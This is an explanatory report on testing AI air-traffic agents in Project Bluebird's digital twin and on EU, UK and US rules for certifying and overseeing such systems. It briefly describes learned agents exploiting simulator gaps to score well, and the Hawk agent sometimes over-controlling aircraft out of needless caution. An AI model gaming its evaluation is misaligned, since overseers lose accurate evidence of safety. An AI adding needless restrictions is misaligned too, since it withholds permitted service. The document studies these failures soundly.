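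Two aircraft of the same type rarely climb or descend in quite the same way. Their weights, their airlines' procedures and their pilots' habits differ, and the controller does not know most of these. The standard model, EUROCONTROL's BADA, ignores this variation and gives each type one set of values. Leaving aside a correction for air temperature, it calculates

rate of climb = *f* × (thrust − drag) × airspeed / weight,

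where *f* is the share of the spare energy that goes into height instead of speed. The Bluebird team keeps this equation, which rules out physically absurd flights, but learns some of the values in it from past traffic. For a descent, the drag at height *h* is

drag(*h*) = average drag(*h*) + α₁φ₁(*h*) + α₂φ₂(*h*) + …

Each φ is a typical pattern in how real flights differ from the average, perhaps more drag high up and less lower down. Each α sets how strongly one flight shows that pattern. The twin draws the α values at random from a distribution fitted to past flights, so the same aircraft can descend differently each time an agent repeats an exercise.

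The team has published several comparisons with real flights and with the simulator at NATS's training college:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Time that Boeing 737-800s take to descend, simulated and real | the two distributions differ by 32 seconds on average |
| Average error in descent rate, same type, over one week | 566 feet a minute, against 1,009 for BADA |
| Average error in airspeed, same flights | 17 knots, against 23 for BADA |
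| Aircraft in the three examination exercises that stayed within 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet of the college's version | 100%, 98% and 92% |

The twin clearly improves on BADA, but its errors are still large by a controller's standards. If the predicted descent rate is wrong by 566 feet a minute, the predicted altitude is off by about 1,130 feet after two minutes, which is more than the required vertical separation. The test week was in July 2019 and the training data came from July to September 2019, so a week from another season would have been a harder test. In the examination exercises, the team checked by hand that the aircraft outside the limits had neither created nor removed a conflict.

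### How a simulator can hide an agent's mistakes

If the agent and the simulator use the same model of how aircraft climb, the agent's climb forecasts will always come true in the simulation. Suppose both assume that an aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, and the agent allows it three minutes to climb 6,000 feet out of another aircraft's way. The simulated aircraft will always get there in time, but a heavily loaded real one that climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute would still be 1,500 feet too low. This is a common-cause failure, because the same wrong figure causes the agent's error and keeps the simulator from revealing it.

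The twin's random variation makes this less likely. The designers also show agents only a wind forecast, not the wind that actually moves the aircraft. Neither measure helps with what the twin leaves out. The twin cannot yet simulate holding patterns or instructions that take effect later, and it treats a minimum speed as an exact one (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*). Agents that learn by trial and error are especially likely to exploit such gaps, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

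Errors in controllers' records can also count against a good agent. The records sometimes show "descend now" when the real instruction was to descend when ready, so a simulated aircraft would leave its level too early. The team corrects these entries by checking on radar when the real aircraft began to descend.

Keane and colleagues organise such checks in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. Theirs covers the incoming data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the connection to the agents. They do not yet claim that the twin has met the standard, and describe the document as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. They also assume that the twin and an agent can each be assured separately, but accept that the two together could behave in ways neither analysis would predict. In the case of the heavily loaded aircraft,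 the twin could be accurate on average and the agent could reason correctly from its forecasts, yet the pair would approve an unsafe climb.

### Two agents and one conflict

Hawk, the simpler of the two agents that have taken the examination, follows rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Its main rules keep aircraft apart, and others shorten routes and bring aircraft to their cruising heights. It works out only the next instruction. Falcon, the other agent, writes a complete plan for each aircraft as a series of waypoints and heights, and uses an evolutionary method to optimise the plans of all the aircraft that affect one another. The method makes random variations on a plan, scores them, concentrates the next batch around the best ones and repeats.

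In this example, two aircraft are 40 nautical miles apart and flying straight toward each other at 450 knots each. The eastbound one is at 30,000 feet and needs to climb to 36,000. The westbound one is at 36,000 and needs to descend to 30,000. They will pass in 2 minutes 40 seconds.

Hawk can tell both aircraft to turn 15 degrees right. If they are 35 miles apart when they finish turning, they fly in opposite directions on parallel tracks about nine miles apart. They can change height immediately, because that sideways distance is enough whatever their heights. After they pass each other, Hawk sends them back to their routes, and each has flown little more than a mile extra.

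Falcon might find a cheaper plan in which neither aircraft turns and both change height immediately. If each climbs or descends at 2,000 feet a minute, they reach the same height while still 17.5 miles apart, and the plan keeps the required separation throughout. A search that tests only the predicted paths would prefer it to Hawk's solution. The last column shows what happens if the eastbound aircraft starts its climb a minute late and climbs half as fast:

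| Time | Distance apart | Height difference as planned | Height difference with the slow climb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 40 miles | 6,000 feet | 6,000 feet |
| 1:00 | 25 miles | 2,000 feet | 4,000 feet |
| 1:30 | 17.5 miles | 0 | 2,500 feet |
| 2:00 | 10 miles | 2,000 feet | 1,000 feet |
| 2:20 | 5 miles | 3,300 feet | 0 |
| 2:40 | 0 | 4,700 feet | 1,000 feet |

### Separation without another instruction

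NATS teaches trainees to give fail-safe instructions, which keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. Hawk's parallel headings meet this standard for the two aircraft in the example, but the straight exchange of heights does not, because it depends on both pilots responding promptly. A controller could also clear the lower aircraft to 32,000 feet and the upper one to 33,000, then finish the exchange once they have passed. If the radio failed after the first clearances, the aircraft would still pass 1,000 feet apart.

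The habit matters even more when a program hands control back to a person. A controller needs time to learn the traffic, and the experiments on conflict detectors suggest that people who watch a reliable program may not already fully understand it. Suppose an agent allows the straight exchange and would turn one aircraft if the climb is slow, but stops working after one minute. The controller then has 80 seconds to notice the slow climb before separation is lost. If the agent had used 32,000 and 33,000 feet instead, the controller would take over two aircraft that will pass safely, and the worst result would be a delayed climb.

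Fail-safe instructions add some distance or delay, and their protection ends as new aircraft enter the sector. An aircraft on a fixed heading will also eventually leave the sector. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) presents Mallard, a newer agent meant to solve this last problem in airspace with fixed parallel lanes. In a head-on conflict, Mallard can move the aircraft into lanes seven miles apart. Satellite navigation keeps each aircraft within a mile of its lane, so they stay at least five miles apart. If the radio fails, they keep following their lanes.

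Before issuing an instruction, Mallard simulates the next hour with different winds and slow pilots, and tests what would happen if nobody could give instructions for 15 minutes. If a solution creates another conflict, Mallard tries to resolve that too. After three such steps without success, it goes back and tries something else. This addresses the weakness that instructors found in Hawk and Falcon, but the developers have tried Mallard only in simplified situations. Its safety checks also run on the same twin used for the examination, so an error in the twin could affect both.

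### The examination

NATS's basic course for controllers of high-altitude traffic lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in an invented sector called Medway. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) describe adapting the course for AI agents over 15 workshops with controllers and instructors. Agents may practise on the training exercises as often as they like. The examination is three other 30-minute exercises, which the team keeps hidden. An instructor watches each run, writes a report and grades each competency on a four-point scale. A separate assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. An agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

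The agents face four of the course's six competencies:

- safety, which includes the fail-safe habit as well as the minimum distances;
- controlling, such as turning aircraft accurately and timing climbs well;
- planning, which means foreseeing conflicts and preparing for them;
- coordination, which means delivering each aircraft to the next sector at the agreed place and height.

The team left out communication and human factors, which for a trainee include resilience after a mistake. Agents send instructions as text in a fixed format and can send several at once, whereas only one person can speak at a time on a real frequency. At Überlingen, the controller's first instruction to the Tupolev took nearly eight seconds, so ten like it would take nearly 80 seconds, not counting the pilots' replies. Agents also do not have to check that pilots repeat instructions correctly or negotiate with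 neighbouring sectors, and the team can switch off the simulated wind if an agent cannot handle it.

A test that depends on people's judgement is useful only if the judges broadly agree. To check this, at least seven instructors graded each of 19 recorded runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The average rank correlation between two instructors was 0.59, but this adds little evidence, because a W of 0.64 with seven judges already implies a correlation of about 0.58. Agreement was far lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so chance does not explain it. The instructors were also as consistent about agents as about people. Still, two instructors could easily disagree about a borderline run, so the assessor's comparison of all three reports is important.

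### The grades and the faults

| Agent and trial | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory | unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | unsatisfactory | satisfactory | satisfactory | satisfactory |

Falcon did well in coordination because its developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit conditions. Its controlling looked less like the techniques the college teaches, since it favoured highly optimised paths over orderly, repeatable ones. Falcon never lost separation, but the assessor noted several situations where it had not ensured safety. The straight exchange of heights in the example would probably attract the same criticism.

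In January, three of Hawk's aircraft failed to reach their agreed exit heights. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk did not send it round in a circle to lose height. The assessor also found Hawk's plans short-term. The developers then changed the rules so that Hawk detected conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height.

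Safety remained the exception. The published comments on Hawk list one unsafe instruction, which it tried to correct with new headings, and six cases where it failed to ensure separation, although the aircraft never came too close. Carvell and colleagues do not say which round these comments come from. Neither agent lost separation, so both would have received full marks on a test that counted only such losses.

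Hawk may have improved in August partly because its developers had some knowledge of the exercises. The paper mentions only three examination exercises, so Hawk apparently took the same ones twice, and the developers writing its rules had read detailed reports on its first attempt before the second. The college has 12 versions of the assessment, according to Keane and colleagues, so using a new set would be a simple remedy.

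In an account published by CANSO, the project team says the aim of the first trial was not to pass or fail. The team attributes one agent's problems to a lack of processing power and considers the design sound. Those problems would still matter in live control, because a correct instruction is useless if it arrives after the aircraft have passed.

### What controllers made of the agents

In a later study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026), controllers watched Hawk and Falcon and commented aloud. New circles on the display marked the aircraft that had influenced an agent's decision, and new lines showed Falcon's plans. The circles helped controllers to diagnose mistakes. In one case Hawk had treated a faster aircraft behind a slower one as a danger, although it was catching up at only 12 knots. At that speed it would gain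 one mile every five minutes, so if the two were eight miles apart, the controller would have 15 minutes before they were too close.

In another case, controllers said Hawk was over-controlling because it kept an aircraft on a fixed heading when they thought it could resume its own route. Hawk was therefore sometimes too cautious and sometimes failed to ensure separation. Widening its safety margins would make the excess caution worse.

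Controllers found Falcon harder to follow because it displayed plans for many aircraft at once. Their trust also fell when an agent repeated a mistake. These preliminary findings concern whether controllers could understand the agents, not whether the controllers would have stopped an unsafe instruction in time.

### ARGOS and agents that learn

EUROCONTROL is developing a prototype called ARGOS, which Carvell and colleagues consider the closest any system has come to automating controllers' decisions. It is not in operation. Like Hawk, it relies on heuristics, or practical rules, rather than machine learning. ARGOS has no published grade on the Bluebird course, so its closeness to operation does not show that it would do better on safety.

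Bluebird has also developed an agent that learns by trial and error. Such agents tend to issue a stream of tiny corrections, which no pilot could follow by radio. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) penalise the agent for frequent instructions during training, then merge each remaining burst into a single instruction. For example, four turns of 5 degrees could become one turn of 20 degrees. With only five basic actions, the agent navigated about as well as one trained with 37, and it gave far fewer instructions than a version without merging. The experiment covered only horizontal steering, and neither trial in 2025 included the agent.

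Kent and colleagues criticise learned agents because the agents' decisions are hard to explain and researchers often train them in unrealistically simple conditions. The examination could help with the second problem by testing every type of agent on the same traffic. An instructor can judge an instruction without knowing how the agent chose it, but cannot tell from three exercises whether a learned agent would make the same choice in slightly different traffic.

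### What a pass would show

A pass would show that a program can manage a beginner's sector in a way that experienced instructors consider safe and orderly. The test is stricter than most simulations because it assesses how an agent keeps aircraft apart as well as whether it does. Pepper and colleagues say that the agents are already close to human performance in routine situations. Hawk's three satisfactory grades partly support this claim, but the safety grade matters most.

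For a human trainee, the course leads only to more advanced training. Controllers take three years to train in all, according to Silicon UK's *UK Researchers Develop Train AI To Aid Air-Traffic Controllers*. An examiner can also assume much that the exercises don't test, such as that a human trainee will ask for help when a pilot reports smoke in the cabin. An agent may have only the abilities its developers built or trained, so the same grade is weaker evidence of how it would handle the unexpected.

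The examination is also too short to measure rare errors. Even if an agent had no losses of separation in 90 minutes, its true rate could statistically be as high as two an hour. Running one sector at 50 times real speed for a day would produce 1,200 hours of traffic, and no losses in that time would lower the limit to one in 400 hours. No instructor could watch that much traffic, so the twin has an automatic measure called technical safety. It allows for wide uncertainty in each aircraft's path and checks whether the aircraft would stay separated without further instructions. This comes close to the instructors' standard, but its accuracy is limited by the twin's model of the aircraft.

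In autumn 2025, NATS put the project's technology to a lower-stakes use, assessing applicants for controller training on a platform based on it (NATS, 2026).

### What shadow running could add

The project also plans shadow trials of its agents on live data from a real sector. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, told the Financial Times that the aim was to compare the agents' decisions with the controllers', according to Silicon UK. Aerospace America reported that preparatory trials on recorded flights would lead to live trials in 2026. The live trials would expose the agents to real weather, late pilots and odd requests instead of designed exercises.

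Keane and colleagues want the twin to check live data by warning when they arrive late and comparing them with historical records. It should also alert the agent when traffic falls outside the conditions for which the twin is valid, and in future the agent might then hand back control. But a storm could push many aircraft outside those conditions at once, and the controller would receive all of them at the busiest moment. Waymo's remote staff had the same problem during the San Francisco power cut.

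Disagreements are hard to interpret because two different instructions can both be safe. Suppose an agent and a controller differ in 100 of 500 decisions, and instructors who don't know which choices are the agent's judge five of them unsafe. The agent agreed with the controller 80 percent of the time, and 1 percent of its decisions were judged unsafe. Another agent might agree with the controller in 490 cases and make unsafe choices in the other ten. Its agreement rate would be 98 percent, but it would have made twice as many unsafe decisions.

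A shadow trial also cannot show where the agent's own instructions would have led, because the real aircraft follow the controller. If the agent would turn an aircraft left and the controller turns it right, the researchers can reset the agent to the real traffic after each decision, but then it never faces the results of its earlier decisions. They can instead let the twin simulate the left turn and everything that follows, but this brings back the simulator's errors. Running both versions would show which faults come from single decisions and which build up over time. Neither version tests whether a controller could take over from the agent in the middle of a busy hour. Testing that would need separate trials in which the agent stops without warning.

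## The rules on who must check these systems

In Europe, an air traffic provider would need regulators' approval before its controllers could use a program like Hawk that proposed turns and climbs, which the controller would then decide whether to pass on to the pilot. A city might not need approval for a program that timed the lights at 500 junctions using a rule it had learned in a simulator, because the main legal duties apply only to a "safety component", and it is debatable whether signal timing is one.

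### The controllers' tool in Europe

Under a 2023 EU regulation, equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft must have a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). For less critical equipment, an approved manufacturer or the air traffic provider can itself declare that the equipment meets the rules.

The provider must also assess how the tool will change its service. An older regulation, 2017/373, requires a documented argument that the service will be safe after the change and will stay safe, along with measurements that would show if it did not. The provider notifies its national authority, which decides whether to review the argument. The authority must review it if the argument is unfamiliar or complex and the consequences could be severe. A tool that learned its advice from data would almost certainly meet both conditions. The provider's assessment can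 find problems that the certificate doesn't cover, such as advice that appears on a screen controllers rarely check.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority people keep. The last two columns of this table are illustrations:

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | A tool for controllers at this level | What the controller needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
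| 1A: augmentation | the person | highlights aircraft that may come too close | the limits of its predictions |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | the person, with help in choosing | proposes a turn or climb | the reason, in time to reject it |
| 2A: cooperation | the system, on tasks set in advance; the person can override it | tells aircraft to change radio frequency | notice of what it has done |
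| 2B: collaboration | both, sharing a goal and adjusting who does what | takes over some conflicts during a busy spell | a clear display of who is handling which aircraft |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | the system, with a person monitoring remotely | runs a quiet sector | a warning early enough to take over |
| 3B: unsupervised automation | the system alone | runs a sector with nobody watching | nothing, since no controller takes part |

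Under EASA's definitions, the imagined tool is at level 1B. It would be at level 2 if it could send its own instructions to the cockpit. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap* numbers its levels differently. It puts a system at level 2 when a controller makes the final decision on the system's solution, which is still level 1 under EASA's definitions.

EASA assigns the level by formal authority, which may not match what happens in practice. If controllers accept 99 percent of the proposals within two seconds, the tool is in effect making the decisions. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions.

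The explanation the tool must give depends on who needs it. A controller might need only "turn right, because the other aircraft is climbing slowly", but needs it within seconds. An accident investigator can wait days but will want the exact inputs and the model version. The guidance therefore also covers data recording, both for investigations and for monitoring the tool in service.

Monitoring is supposed to reveal when performance declines or the traffic no longer resembles the training data. The provider could track how often controllers reject proposals, but that rate is hard to interpret because it may rise when the advice gets worse and fall when controllers stop checking it. Instructors could find the cause of a change by reviewing a random sample of accepted and rejected proposals.

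EASA has so far assumed in its guidance that a model is frozen when it is approved. The tool therefore cannot learn overnight from the day's rejected proposals. Its maker can retrain it separately, test the new version and submit it as another change. Known mistakes take longer to fix this way, but the version in the control room is always the one that was tested.

The guidance also limits how critical a learned component can be. Air traffic software has four assurance levels, of which level 1 is the most demanding. At first EASA will accept learned components only at levels 3 and 4, and those that find patterns in unlabelled data only at level 4. The provider of the imagined tool would have to show that a bad proposal has limited consequences, because the controller would reject it or conflict alert would sound. The experiments on conflict detectors give a regulator reason to question whether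 the controller would reject it.

### EASA's rules in late 2026

This guidance is not yet a general rule, but EASA has applied it to individual certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one product. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to each branch of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations on air traffic providers, their equipment and controllers' licences among those affected.

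In June 2026 EASA published a draft of its next guidance, which adds programs that learn by trial and error, systems based on explicit rules or knowledge, and level 3. Comments closed on 12 August. EASA's paper for September still called the specifications a proposal, and its list of recent work did not include the second proposal. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, dates this phase of the work from 2024 to 2027. A provider that applied in late 2026 would therefore have to agree much of its evidence with the regulators case by case.

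### Why the AI Act leaves aviation to aviation law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is a general law whose strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes road traffic but not air traffic. Instead, Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

The reason, according to an amending law of July 2026 reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that civil aviation has its own technical features and lawmakers did not want to interfere with its existing approvals, authorities and enforcement. That is sensible, because a second certificate from assessors without aviation experience could contradict EASA's. The weakness is that "taking into account" a requirement is less strict than complying with it. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026 but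 sets no deadline for the Commission to finish the aviation rules.

### Whether a signal program counts

Annex III covers AI systems "intended to be used as safety components" in managing and operating road traffic. It therefore covers the imagined signal program only if the program is both an AI system and a safety component.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. A learned timing program does this, but a timetable written by an engineer does not, and a hand-written formula such as MaxPressure probably doesn't either. The Act might therefore apply to only one of two programs that keep the same side street waiting for ten minutes.

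The second condition is harder to apply. Under the amended definition, a component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The amendment excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as "performance optimisation" and "service efficiency", unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

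The maker of the signal program could argue that the program's purpose is to reduce delay. It could also argue that a failure causes queues but not collisions, because ordinary code enforces the minimum greens and the conflict monitor in each cabinet stops crossing greens. An explanatory passage in the 2024 Act supports this case by describing safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. The conflict monitor fits that description, but it contains no AI. The timing program is close to the opposite, a system that the signals need in order to function but that does not protect people.

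The city could reply that queues can be dangerous too. If the program gives too little green time at the end of a motorway exit, the queue can reach the fast lanes. The case for counting the program as high-risk is stronger if it also sets the time that pedestrians get to cross. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI Enters into Force* (2026), from a European transport technology body, gives "traffic management infrastructure" as an example of a high-risk system, which is broader than the law's wording. The maker has the better argument if the program only chooses among safe greens, well away from fast roads.

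The maker is the first to decide whether the program is a safety component. If it decides the program is not one, no authority has to approve that decision before the sale. A city that wants the Act's protections could avoid a dispute over this by writing them into its contract.

### What the city and the maker would have to do

If the program does count, its maker carries out the assessment before sale. The Act requires an outside assessor for some biometric systems on the same list, but not for road traffic systems.

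Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. A city that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. A program that controls 500 junctions and makes a decision for each one every ten seconds makes 50 decisions a second. People can therefore supervise it only by setting limits, such as a maximum red time, and alarms that go off when a junction reaches them.

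The system must also log events automatically, and the maker and the city must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the logs include every decision, they will hold about 780 million entries. A short program could search them for the longest waits, but the logging duty doesn't require this. The search belongs in the plan that the maker must have for monitoring the system after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for such plans, three months before the first duties begin.

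The maker must report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and for major disruption to infrastructure. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A jam that blocks a city until evening is reversible, so it would probably not count unless someone was hurt, for instance because an ambulance arrived late. Reporting rules in aviation are broader. European controllers must report a loss of separation, generally within 72 hours, even if both aircraft land safely. An equivalent rule for roads would cover near misses at signals, which could reveal a bad timing plan before anyone was hurt.

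The duties for road traffic begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the original Act provided. Systems already on the market have longer, and for those meant for public authorities, such as a city, the final deadline is 2 August 2030:

| The city's system | When the duties begin |
|---|---|
| New design, first sold in 2028 | at once |
| In use since June 2027, design unchanged | 2 August 2030 |
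| In use since June 2027, design significantly changed in 2029 | at the change |
| Bought in 2028, same design as one first sold in the EU in June 2027 | 2 August 2030 |

The last row follows from the amendment's explanation that the first sale of a model counts for every later copy. Makers therefore have a reason to sell at least one copy before December 2027. It is less clear whether retraining an old program on new traffic data is a significant change of design. If it isn't, a program's behaviour could change several times before the duties apply to it.

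### The United States: one agency in the air, many on the ground

In the United States, the FAA would both use the controllers' tool and decide whether it was safe. Its Air Traffic Organization employs the controllers and runs their equipment. Since 2005 a separate office, the Air Traffic Safety Oversight Service, has supervised it and approved certain changes, such as new separation standards. Both ultimately answer to the FAA administrator, who is also responsible for budgets and delays. Lawmakers asked the FAA, which runs SMART, how it had tested the system.

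It helps that the overseers work in the agency that holds the data, but the records from Reagan National show that this isn't enough. The NTSB found that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, or about 13 times a day. In 85 of those cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had the data to find these encounters, but it left the helicopter route in place until the collision of January 2025.

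GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026) found a similar gap between plans and practice in the FAA's computer security. The FAA's processes for certifying aircraft and authorising systems followed all the key security practices that GAO had identified. But the FAA had fully achieved only three of its seven objectives for protecting its networks, and only one of the seven FAA entities responsible could show that it had done the monitoring the agency's strategy required. The FAA revised the strategy in March 2026, and the Department of Transportation accepted GAO's recommendations. The audit did not test AI tools, but an agency that fails to monitor its own security plan may also struggle to monitor an AI model for drift.

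The GAO, the NTSB and the transportation department's inspector general are independent of the FAA, which makes their findings more credible. They mostly investigate after a problem appears or when Congress asks, and none of them approves a tool before controllers use it.

Traffic signals belong to states, counties and cities. A federal manual standardises what the lights mean and sets rules on details such as the length of yellow, but no federal agency approves timing software. States and cities set the technical rules in their purchasing specifications, as Ohio does when it requires signal controllers to log broken detectors. One city could therefore demand the same logs and override controls as the AI Act while its neighbour demands neither. In 2012 a coalition of American transport organisations gave the country's signal management an overall grade of D+, based on the agencies' own answers.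 That grade is old, but agencies that rated themselves so poorly were hardly ready to check a program that learns.

### Britain: a licence and a choice of audits

In Britain, NATS runs air traffic control under a licence, and a separate regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, enforces the licence, limits NATS's charges and supervises safety. The licence covers quality of service as well as safety, so the regulator can act over a failure that delays passengers without endangering them.

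Britain kept regulation 2017/373 when it left the EU, so NATS would have to write a safety argument for the controllers' tool, and the regulator would choose whether to review it. The EU's equipment certificates came later and do not apply in Britain, so the regulator's choice matters more than it does in the EU. The review of the 2023 failure found that the regulator had audited none of the upgrades to the flight-plan program. A separate regulator has no conflict of interest over delays and budgets, but it still has to choose what to review, and an unfamiliar AI tool is an obvious choice.

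### Can learned software meet fixed requirements?

In conventional assurance, engineers write down what a program must do, break each requirement into smaller ones, link each of these to the code that carries it out, and test that code. A reviewer can then look for requirements that have no code. The missing logic for duplicate waypoint names at NATS was an omission of this kind.

This method does not work inside a neural network. Engineers can require that the tool never propose a climb through another aircraft's path, but they cannot point to the part of the network that implements this requirement, because the behaviour comes from a very large number of learned values acting together. EASA accepts that requirements still work for the system as a whole but says the learned parts need different methods.

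It proposes "learning assurance", systematic evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Developers must show that the data are correct and represent the conditions of use, that the model performs well on cases it has not seen, and that it remains stable under small disturbances.

The measured error rate depends heavily on the test data. Suppose the tool gives a bad proposal in 0.1 percent of cases in fair weather and 5 percent in storms. If storms make up 1 percent of the test cases, the measured error rate is about 0.15 percent. In a summer when storms make up 10 percent of the real cases, the same tool has an error rate of about 0.6 percent, four times as high.

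Developers are therefore supposed to define in advance the conditions in which the tool may work, such as the weather and the number and types of aircraft. They do this first for the whole system and then for the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for giving limited guidance on how to get from the first definition to the second, and proposes to fill this gap with established methods for designing safety in from the start. For example, "summer traffic with thunderstorms" is clear to a controller, but a developer has to turn it into ranges of wind, speed and climb rate. Even if the data cover each range, they may contain no case that combines strong wind, a full sector and a slow climb.

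To show by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a tool makes dangerous proposals less than once in a million encounters, testers need about three million representative encounters without a dangerous proposal. A simulator can generate that many, but errors in the simulator can hide errors in the tool, as in Project Bluebird. Testers also cannot assume that the result still holds after the model is retrained.

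Pilots' representatives doubt that such evidence is enough. The European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions. It adds that calling a system AI is no reason to accept less control or understanding. EASA agrees that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, but it does not require complete understanding. It wants developers to make systems as understandable as practicable and then reduce the remaining risk by other means. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. A fixed system is easier to assure because the tests apply to the version in service.

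Putting an ordinary program between the tool and the controller could reduce the remaining risk. This checker could project each proposed turn or climb forward and block any that would break the required separation. Engineers can write these rules as fixed requirements and assure the checker by conventional methods, regardless of how the neural network works. The checker would still depend on radar tracks and climb forecasts, and it couldn't help if the tool failed to propose anything.

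The pilots' objection is much less persuasive for a level 1 tool with such a checker, because both the controller and the checker can reject a dangerous instruction without understanding the network. The objection is much stronger at level 3, where there may be nobody to judge an instruction that keeps aircraft the required distance apart but leaves no room for a slow climb or a failed radio.
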